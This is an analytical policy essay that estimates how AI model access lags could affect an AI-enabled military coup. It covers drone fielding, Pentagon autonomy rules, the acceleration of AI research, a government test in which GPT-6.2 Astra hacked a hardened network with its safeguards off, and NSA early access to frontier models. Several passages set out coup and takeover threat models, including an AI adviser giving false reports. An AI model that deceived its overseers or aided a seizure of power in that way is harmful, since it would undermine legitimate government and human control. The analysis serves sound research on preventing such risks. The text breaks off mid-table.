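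In a separate report on the Navy's robots, *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the GAO called for changes to leadership and organisation. According to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*, auditors interviewed 200 officials and found that leaders changed jobs and priorities too often to finish a reorganisation that the Navy itself had identified as necessary more than ten years earlier. Steckler described this kind of delay, and a secretary who wants to move quickly can shorten it only if the next secretary keeps the same priorities.

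### How far the drones act alone

Most of the small drones still need a pilot. The Department of War's account of its first competition shows a soldier steering a drone with a remote control and a headset that displays the view from its camera. An army with 10,000 of these cheap guided weapons can use only as many at once as it has trained pilots.

Machines have had more independence in air defence. Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that since at least the 1980s, armed forces have had defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically once people switch them on, because a person would be too slow. Armed forces have rarely used this automatic mode in war, and in 2003 the Patriot air-defence system was involved in several US friendly-fire incidents. Such weapons defend a ship or a base against air attack, so they would do little to help seize a parliament.

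Weapons that choose their own targets in a wider area remain uncommon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) described them in March as "not yet in widespread development" and noted that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had any. Swarms would probably need further advances in AI or communications. The Pentagon is working on the problem and has chosen seven companies to supply autonomy and control software for Replicator.

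The drones that officials are buying now could shorten the time it takes to field better AI later. If somebody develops software that can fly thousands of them together, the drones will already be built, and only testing and installation will remain. Small onboard computers would still limit what each drone could do, and many cheap models may lack the hardware for the upgrade. Even so, a coup plotter in 2029 might face a delay of months, compared with the years a Replicator planner faced in 2023.

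### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It sorts weapons by what the operator does. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target. A supervised weapon can select targets itself, but a person can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human action.

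The directive does not ban any of these, though many news reports have said it does. It requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials have deliberately kept *appropriate* flexible, and the Congressional Research Service stresses that judgement does not mean manual control. A commander who decides where, when and why to release an autonomous weapon may satisfy the rule without approving each target.

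The rest of the directive can slow fielding considerably:

- **Testing.** Developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions.
- **Retesting.** If machine learning or anything else changes how the weapon operates, it goes back through testing.
- **Senior review.** Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need", but must now notify Congress.

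Because of the retesting rule, a unit could not replace the model inside an autonomous weapon as easily as a headquarters replaced Claude inside Maven. However, the directive does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed systems, so it adds nothing to the fielding lag of cyber units, which is already the shortest. It also would not cover an AI adviser that gives false reports during a coup, because the adviser is not a weapon.

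The directive has a wider gap as a protection against coups. Officials wrote it mainly to prevent accidents and unlawful attacks in war, and it deals much less with who may command a large autonomous force. A general who deliberately ordered armed drones to attack the legislature would still meet its requirement for human judgement.

Trump's June 2026 order on AI and national security could narrow this gap, since he told the Pentagon to revise the directive so that AI systems respect the chain of command. The White House text defines that chain as the properly designated people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". By that definition, an order to overthrow the government falls outside the chain of command, even if a four-star general gives it. To apply this definition, the Pentagon would need weapons that can recognise such an order, or people positioned to block it.

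The revision was due on 3 September. As of early December it does not appear to have been published, though the department could have revised the policy quietly. By law the department has 30 days to tell the congressional defence committees about any change. Small Wars Journal expected that the new version might loosen the rules for lower-risk systems while keeping people involved in lethal decisions.

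Officials also have to settle what they are regulating. In July, when nobody could agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions. Congress may act before officials do. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force.

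### What war has sped up

People who expect armed forces to catch up often argue that war ends peacetime delays. Ukraine is a good test because it has had strong reason to hurry since February 2022. It has used cheap drones in large numbers, by some estimates as many as 10,000 a month. Scharre said that Ukraine sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars and largely neutralised the Black Sea fleet, using sea drones that cost a few tens of millions in total.

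Yet in October 2025, more than three and a half years into the full-scale war, Scharre said the tens of thousands of drones at the front were still mostly remote-controlled and were not really cooperating with one another.

The war has also created a strong reason to remove human pilots. Each side jams the other's radio signals, and a pilot who loses the signal loses the drone. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09 argued in War on the Rocks that this had made AI-enabled weapons necessary. One common answer is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target. This is a small, specialised program, far removed from a frontier model, and a person still launches the drone and picks the target before the software takes over.

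In a speech on 30 September 2026, Hegseth drew the lesson from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars and that what matters is a system built to adapt (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Drone Dominance Program copies this approach by connecting manufacturers to frontline testing units, which lets the manufacturers change their designs every week or month.

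Israel has used AI more to choose targets than to fly weapons. Its army used machine learning to help find targets in the 11-day Gaza war of May 2021, and on a much larger scale after October 2023. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, people still approved the strikes and dropped the bombs, but the approval had become close to a formality.

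The American cases allow a rough comparison of speeds:

| System | Starting point | Evidence of use or delivery | Time between them | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude inside Maven | Available at secret level, November 2024 | Suggested targets in the Iran war, by May 2026 | At most 18 months | Decided what to strike |
| Replacement models inside Maven | Order to remove Claude, March 2026 | In use "months" before September 2026 | About 4 months or less | Decided what to strike |
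| Replicator systems | Programme announced, August 2023 | Hundreds fielded by August 2025 | 2 years | Largely undisclosed |
| Drone Dominance drones | Programme launched, late 2025 | First batch accepted by June 2026 | Roughly half a year | Piloted them |

These rows differ in more than whether there was a war. The quickest change was to software and had the defence secretary's backing, while Replicator began in peacetime with a smaller budget. The Iran war also did not prevent the shortage of drone parts in August. The evidence from all three countries suggests that war makes armed forces buy, adapt and use things faster, but giving machines control over their own actions takes longer.

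The timing argument therefore shouldn't use a single fielding lag, because the lag varies too much across a force. Suppose a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before release, and classified networks get it two months after release, as the unclassified portal did with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A headquarters that then needs four months to fit the model into Maven would be nine months behind the laboratory. A unit that instead waits two years for new robots would be 29 months behind, and it may still need people to operate them when they arrive.

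### Whose cooperation officers still need

Armed forces have so far used frontier models in headquarters, while narrower software or human pilots have controlled the machines in the field. As a result, AI has reduced the need for staff officers more than the need for soldiers.

The clearest case is planning. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used generative AI to write corps and division orders for operations in Latin America in about six weeks, instead of the usual nine to twelve months. This is an anecdote from a department that wants to promote its tools, and it leaves out how many people did the work and how good the orders were. But if a small team can plan a large operation in weeks, plotters need to recruit fewer planners, and fewer people get the chance to refuse or warn somebody.

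Carrying out the plan still requires soldiers to move the drones, launch them, fly most of them and keep them working, and any of those soldiers can refuse. A drone that explodes on impact can kill a minister but cannot arrest one or hold a building. Other units may also be able to shoot it down, since the armed forces have been buying far more defences against drones than attack drones, at least for the Middle East. Officers who tried to seize power with the equipment of 2026 would still face the contest over expectations that Singh described, and could not win it just by having more machines.

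The Pentagon is now reorganising, which could change this. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star commander. It should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The project's leaders planned to instruct the services on robotics career fields by 4 December 2026 and to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January.

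A single headquarters should shorten the fielding lag, because it can buy, train and experiment without negotiating among the services. It could also concentrate authority over autonomous weapons in fewer hands, which Forethought's proposed limit on any one person's control of military AI is meant to prevent. How serious this is depends on whether the commander will direct drones in operations or mostly supply them to others. The new command still needs legislation, and Congress could include a limit of that kind in it. But the project's leaders noted in their memo that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate whatever authorities he already has.

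## How much a few months' lead is worth

A cyber headquarters may get a model five to eleven months after the laboratory that trained it started using it, and a unit that has to wait for new robots may be 29 months behind the laboratory. These delays matter only if newer models can do things that older ones cannot, and if whoever has the newer models can act before the others catch up.

### From months to capability

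AI improves partly because developers use more computing power and partly because they find better algorithms, the methods for building and training a model. To measure the second kind of progress, researchers estimate how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model of the same quality. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They estimated that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. For a lag in months, this gives

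efficiency gap = 6^(lag ÷ 12)

In the fast-adoption example, a president who first gets a model on the day of its public release has a seven-month head start over field units. The gap is then 6^(7/12), or about 2.8. Someone with seven-month-old algorithms could still train an equally good model with about 2.8 times as much computing power, which a large company or a government could afford.

If automated research made progress ten times faster, the same seven months would contain 70 months of progress at the old pace. A rival would need 6^(70/12), or about 35,000, times as much computing power to close the gap, and none could buy that much. Even a one-month lag, the Pentagon's target for new models, would create a 4.5-fold gap, larger than the one seven months creates at the old pace.

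The figure of 35,000 makes the difference in ability sound larger than it is. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, so each doubling adds roughly 0.12 points on their scale. Ten times as much progress therefore makes the capability gap ten times as wide, not 12,000 times. For comparison, GPT-5 scores 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Extra computing power to make up seven months | Gap on the capability scale | Length of tasks the newer model can do |
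|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 2.8 times | 0.17 points | 1.9 times as long |
| Twice as fast | 8 times | 0.35 points | 3.6 times as long |
| Ten times as fast | 35,000 times | 1.7 points | About 600 times as long |

The last column uses the link Ho and colleagues found between a model's score and the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a person would need. In the first row, the newer model could do a two-hour task when the older one could manage about an hour. In the last row, it could do a task of 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks. The 600-hour figure extrapolates far beyond their data, but it illustrates why a fixed lag could matter much more if research sped up.

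The starting figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mainly because they had only three model families for judging the effect of computing power. At those rates, a seven-month lag could be worth anything from nothing to a factor of about ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three other estimates of roughly three- or fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the cost of matching a capability level already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

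The arithmetic also leaves out growth in computing power. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 points a year overall, but would have gained only about 0.3 from better algorithms alone. With computing power included, a seven-month lag at the old pace is worth 0.32 points, nearly twice the figure in the first row.

Benchmark scores also don't show which skills a model has. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and a model can be unusually good at hacking or poor at planning without this showing in a single score. Scores also don't show whether the gap includes a threshold where a model goes from failing at an important task to succeeding.

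### Evidence that research is speeding up

AI already does part of the research at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models, and the share doesn't translate directly into speed, since a company would probably hand over the easiest work first. At OpenAI, researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month by October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

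Judging which research is worth doing may be a harder test of ability than writing code. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The benchmark doesn't test whether the preferred research would have produced better results. At difficult points in real research sessions at Anthropic, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

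The best outside evidence on the overall pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of a combined capability index, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

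The estimate depends heavily on the method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's evaluators wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning.

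A doubling is still far from the tenfold acceleration behind the figure of 35,000. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explained how the two relate. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If capability is improving twice as fast without a matching acceleration in compute, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. But researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. If the two inputs matter equally, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms:

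speed-up in researchers' work = (speed-up in algorithms)²

That implies researchers are working four to nine times faster. Cotra raised her guess to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. Researchers might therefore already be working ten times faster while algorithms improve only two or three times faster. By the same formula, for algorithms to improve ten times faster, researchers would have to work a hundred times faster, unless they also got more computing power or AI used what they had much better.

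This makes the tenfold case a possible future, perhaps a near one, rather than a description of 2026. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though he thought better algorithms had contributed most to recent capability growth. If he is right about computing power, a shortage of chips for experiments could slow the compounding.

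Outsiders may learn of an acceleration in AI progress late. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling of the pace two or three months after it began, provided the data were not too noisy, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. The method also needs test scores, which laboratories can withhold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. A government that relied on the public version would have judged the laboratory's lead less accurately.

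### One model generation in a hacking test

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a comparison of how successive OpenAI models did at breaking into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. The results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the run counts, times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

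| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, so someone who had Astra while everyone else had Sol could have broken into this network when nobody else could. The next step only made success about three times faster and cheaper. A lead of the same length can therefore be worth a great deal or fairly little, depending on whether it includes a jump from failure to success.

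AISI's test gave the models some important advantages. AISI turned off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained that no security team was watching the network. The result does not show that either model could break into a military command system, which would have guards, different software and probably better isolation from the internet.

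Still, the network was much better protected than AISI's earlier ones. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, and planted no weakness for a model to find. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to remain unbeaten for much longer. AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's rating of both successful models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

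The dates also illustrate what a seven-month lag could mean. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed in an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. From 10 to 13 November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the hardened simulation. Part of the improvement may have come earlier than these dates suggest, because the two models come from different laboratories and AISI had not yet tried other companies' models on Zero Energy.

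The Pentagon opened the ChatGPT service on its unclassified portal on 31 August with GPT-5.4, an older model than the one that failed. Officers with nothing better would have fallen short of this threshold, though a cyber unit with its own classified supply of models might have met it.

### How far ahead the laboratories are

Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess how good the laboratories' unreleased models were. Kaplan then published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models since 2023. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had released a similar curve in November and suggested that laboratories use such measurements to set common limits on the pace of development.

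Anthropic's chart included three internal models, from August, September and November, that the public could not yet use in early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI's curve also included an unreleased November model.

Anthropic had therefore kept the August model internal for at least three months, the same length as the internal lead in the earlier examples. But a company may train a model as an experiment and never intend to sell it, so this is not quite the same as delaying a finished product. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and may have been better than the August model at many tasks. The advantage that matters is the gap between the best internal model and the best public one. With the November model, Anthropic had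 such an advantage again within weeks of its latest release.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra about a week before OpenAI released it, so OpenAI had a nearly finished version for at least that long before the release. It presumably had one earlier, but the test does not show how much earlier.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including internal models raised the estimated acceleration of progress at Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. He also quotes Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. If that is even roughly right, armed forces could receive a laboratory's newest model and still get much less out of it than the laboratory does, because they could not run as many copies or let them work for as long.

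But loss curves are a poor guide to who could seize power. As Kaplan noted, pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in hacking ability. Laboratories that want rivals and governments to know the size of their lead would have to publish more than these curves.

### Rivals with similar models

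A laboratory that is months ahead of an army may not be months ahead of other laboratories. In late 2025, the ten highest-scoring models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 points of one another and included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. At 0.55 points a year, that gap is a little over four months of progress. By November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had new internal models, so neither could assume it alone had made the latest advance.

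The leading laboratories do not control most of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. This leaves other companies and governments with the hardware to compete, though Epoch AI expected the leading laboratories' share to grow.

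Catching up may require less hardware than people had thought. Anthropic revealed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that other groups could therefore build powerful models without the enormous data centres that governments might monitor. Another user replied that "most" might not include Mythos and Fable, the strongest models. Either way, a rival would have to discover or steal Anthropic's algorithms to match the company's results with as little compute.

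A chief executive who tried to seize power with a new model would thus face other companies that could use models nearly as good to help the government. Forethought thinks the risk of an AI-enabled coup is significantly higher if there is only one leading project, but still serious if there are several. Rival companies can help only if they notice the attempt in time and are willing to act.

Rivalry between laboratories would also offer less protection if research accelerated. At ten times the current pace, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's rate, or a nearly 400-fold gain in training efficiency. The second laboratory might then be no more able to resist the first than the armed forces would be.

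Close rivalry weakens the timing argument's fifth premise, because it makes a company less likely to take power before officers have a chance to. But it does not give officers better models than anyone else. They would still have to overcome a government that could ask several laboratories for help, unless the laboratories' newest models reached the officers first.

### Defenders and factories

Defenders can use the same models, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners could, but attacking can be much faster than repairing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in took less than a day, while the US official who wanted to lock down Mythos in June expected hardening the government's systems to take a few weeks. If attackers and defenders get such a model on the same day, the attackers may have several weeks to use it before the repairs are done. Defenders who get it during a three-month internal lead may be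 able to finish those repairs before the attackers start.

So far there is little sign that stronger public models have overwhelmed ordinary defences. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5. This is weak evidence about coups, because Fable has safeguards against hacking and a survey of the public does not measure attacks on military networks. It would also miss a small number of successful attacks on important targets.

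Physical force takes longer however good the model is, because someone still has to build the machines. Forethought cites an estimate that operating a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and might cost less than $1 once production expands, so a plotter would have to wait for that to happen.

An early actor can preempt others only if it can finish acting within its head start, so whether a lead is long enough depends on the action. Five months is ample time for a break-in that takes 15 hours, provided the target is no better defended than AISI's network, but it is too short to build factories that take two years. Faster research could shorten the design work for those factories much more than their construction.

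This makes a lead most useful in cyber operations, where officers' lag is also likely to be shortest. A cyber headquarters five months behind could still be a full model generation behind, and the UK test shows that one generation can determine whether an attack works.

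## Which parts of the state get new models first

Political leaders, intelligence services and the armed forces overlap in the United States, although the timing argument treats them as separate and assumes the first two get new models before the third. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spy agency, is part of the Department of Defense, and an Army general runs it. By April 2026 the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for a wide release, while the civilian agency that defends most government networks did not have it. A few people in uniform can therefore be among the first to get a model that infantry brigades may not use for years.

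### Testers and users

The government's main testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a civilian body in the Commerce Department that evaluates models before companies release them. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the department since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web noted that these agreements are voluntary, have no basis in statute and don't let the government block a release. A month later, the Commerce Department used export controls to much the same effect as blocking a release.

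The NSA appears to have been able to use Mythos as well as test it. Anthropic gave the preview to around 40 organisations but named only 12 of them. Axios reported that the NSA was one of the others, even though its parent department had blacklisted the company. CAISI was reportedly testing the model too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, had received a briefing on Mythos but not the model, according to Axios. It is unclear why, though the administration had spent a year cutting the agency's capacity.

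In April, nobody outside the NSA seemed to know how it was using Mythos, while most organisations were searching their own systems for weaknesses. By June there were claims that the agency was using it for attacks, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working there (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Small Wars Journal described the engineers' job as evaluating and hardening models. Both accounts could be true, since finding a weakness takes the same skills whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

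Britain arranges this differently. The NSA's counterparts there said they had access to Mythos through the UK AI Security Institute, a civilian testing body. The White House, by contrast, discussed having the Pentagon lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

### The June order and the August framework

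President Trump gave the NSA a formal role on 2 June 2026 in an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He told officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

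A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The scheme is voluntary, and Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence.

For the officials who get this access, the access lag is negative:

delay behind the laboratory = internal lead − early access

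If a laboratory uses a model for three months before releasing it, government officials who get it one month before release are two months behind the laboratory. A cyber headquarters that waited until two months after release would be five months behind. If trusted partners received the model before the public, the officials would be even closer to the laboratory, because their 30 days of early access are counted back from the date the partners get it.

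In August the administration showed companies a framework for carrying out the order, but did not plan to make the framework public. According to Axios, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration, not only the NSA, would take part.

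Officials reportedly asked companies for models as close to launch as possible rather than early versions, so a laboratory would still have a new model to itself for a time before the government received it. A laboratory that built a model only for its own use might never submit it, and the order doesn't let the government require it to.

The framework would also limit employees' access during the 30 days. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) took this to mean the company's own staff. If so, the government's reviewers could briefly have freer use of a model than most of the people who built it. But executives might keep their access, and the company would already have had the model for weeks or months.

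| Body | Part of | Position on new models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce Department | Tests models from five companies before release |
| NSA | Department of Defense | Used Mythos by April. Its director decides which models are covered |
| Cyber Command | Department of Defense | Own early access unknown. Shares a leader, a campus and resources with the NSA |
| CISA | Department of Homeland Security | Lacked Mythos in April. Its head advises on which models are covered |
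| National cyber director | White House | Advises on which models are covered |
| Field forces | Department of Defense | No known access before release |

### One general in charge of two organisations

General Joshua Rudd, a special forces officer, took over both the NSA and US Cyber Command on 20 March 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026). Cyber Command is the military headquarters for operations in computer networks. Rudd still held both posts in September, when *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported that he was rebuilding the NSA around China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence to get intelligence to battlefields faster.

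It was unclear how the reorganisation would affect the NSA's relationship with Cyber Command. The reports about Mythos mention only the NSA, and sharing a leader doesn't automatically give Cyber Command's staff permission to use the NSA's tools. But the officer who would request that permission for Cyber Command also runs the NSA.

Cyber Command also has to build software and train people before it can use a model. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) cites budget documents in which the command requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million for 2027. The 2027 request is still less than a fifth of what the Army sought for small drones in 2026. Even a software unit with early access to a model can take some time to put it into use.

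The White House is no more separate. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was picked in November to replace the national cyber director. Three days later, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton is to run the office until the Senate confirms her, alongside his existing intelligence and AI duties. For now, when Rudd consults the cyber director about a new model, he will be consulting the intelligence chief.

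The appointments of Davies and Clayton mean that fewer independent people decide who gets a model, though both are civilians and their moves between departments are not evidence of a plot. Presidents and intelligence services get early access, and so does a serving general who leads an intelligence agency. If he seized power for himself, it would be a military-first seizure.

### What a cyber unit could do without soldiers

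A small cyber unit might be able to read officials' messages, disable a network or spread false orders. It would struggle to hold power by those means alone, because it could not arrest ministers or keep a parliament closed. Disabling a network might not even help a coup, which depends on officers believing that the government has already lost. Officers who lose contact with the government may instead suspect a foreign attack and wait for the government's orders.

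Even in Forethought's scenario of a corrupted AI adviser, the plotters have to occupy government buildings. A cyber unit would need soldiers for that, unless the armed forces had enough autonomous weapons for the unit to hijack and use instead.

The soldiers who occupied the buildings would not need AI. A cyber unit that got frontier models two months after the laboratory could work with an infantry battalion that had never used one, so the relevant delay would be two months rather than the 29 that a unit might wait for new robots. The timing argument is therefore mistaken if it relies on how late most soldiers get AI. However, bringing in a battalion means telling more people about the plot, and any of them could refuse to take part or report it.

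Little public evidence shows whether current models could break into the systems that such a plot would depend on. In June a claim spread online that Mythos had breached the NSA's classified systems. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* traced it to a remark by Senator Mark Warner that an Economist journalist had quoted accurately but others had repeated without context. GovCon Wire treated it as a report about testing. A break-in during a test that the NSA had arranged would be much weaker evidence than a real breach of a rebel unit's chances against guards who did not expect it.

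### Whether early access could stop a coup

Officials who get a model early can use it to repair the networks that a plotter would attack. In the June order, Trump gave the defence secretary, CISA and the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to prioritise cyber defence. He also ordered a clearinghouse, under the treasury secretary, where companies and agencies could work together to find software flaws and distribute repairs.

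Thirty days of early access is about as long as the "few weeks" an official thought the government needed to harden its systems against Mythos. That leaves little time to spare, and it helps only if the defenders have access. In April the NSA had Mythos and CISA did not, although CISA would need it more to defend civilian ministries against military hackers. Trump partly addressed this by telling CISA to help agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure get covered models where appropriate.

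The access logs in the August framework could help investigators notice misuse if someone outside the unit reads them, but they offer little protection against a commander who controls them. The logs also cover only the review period, and an agency might use the model for years afterwards. The Anthropic engineers reportedly inside the NSA might notice something odd, but half a dozen people can't watch a whole agency, and their employer has its own interests.

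Civilians can also take a model away. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 in June and parts of the NSA lost access. This is the best evidence that a general's early access depends on other people's permission. But the restriction targeted foreign access rather than the NSA, so it probably did not test how quickly officials could cut off a rebellious unit. Only parts of the agency lost the model, and a unit with a copy on its own computers might be able to keep using it.

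In a coup, the state would need to cut off only the plotters' access to AI models, because cutting off everyone would also weaken the defenders. Roughly 200 firms lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model on 12 June, according to IBTimes UK. The US government restored access for selected companies and agencies in late June, as the Washington Examiner reported in *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, and had lifted the restrictions by 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) added that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

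Control over these permissions protects a president from officers, but gives everyone else much less protection from the president. Critics across the political spectrum objected to the secrecy of the August framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, asked what could go wrong with "a secret process by which the government gets early access", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the hacking tests could help attackers. But if outsiders don't know who has a model or who may approve its use, they can't easily tell when a president or general has broken the rules.

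### Amodei's evaluators and waiting period

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a more public system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, who would work inside each frontier laboratory with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access, and they have since started work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump later in September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

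Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a laboratory could use any model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to keep AI from building its successors faster than people can follow.

The table shows how this would change the order of access if a laboratory trained a model on day 0 and released it publicly on day 90. It assumes that the government gets the model 30 days before release and military offices get it two months after, with no separate release to trusted partners.

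| Who could use the model, and for what | No waiting period | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
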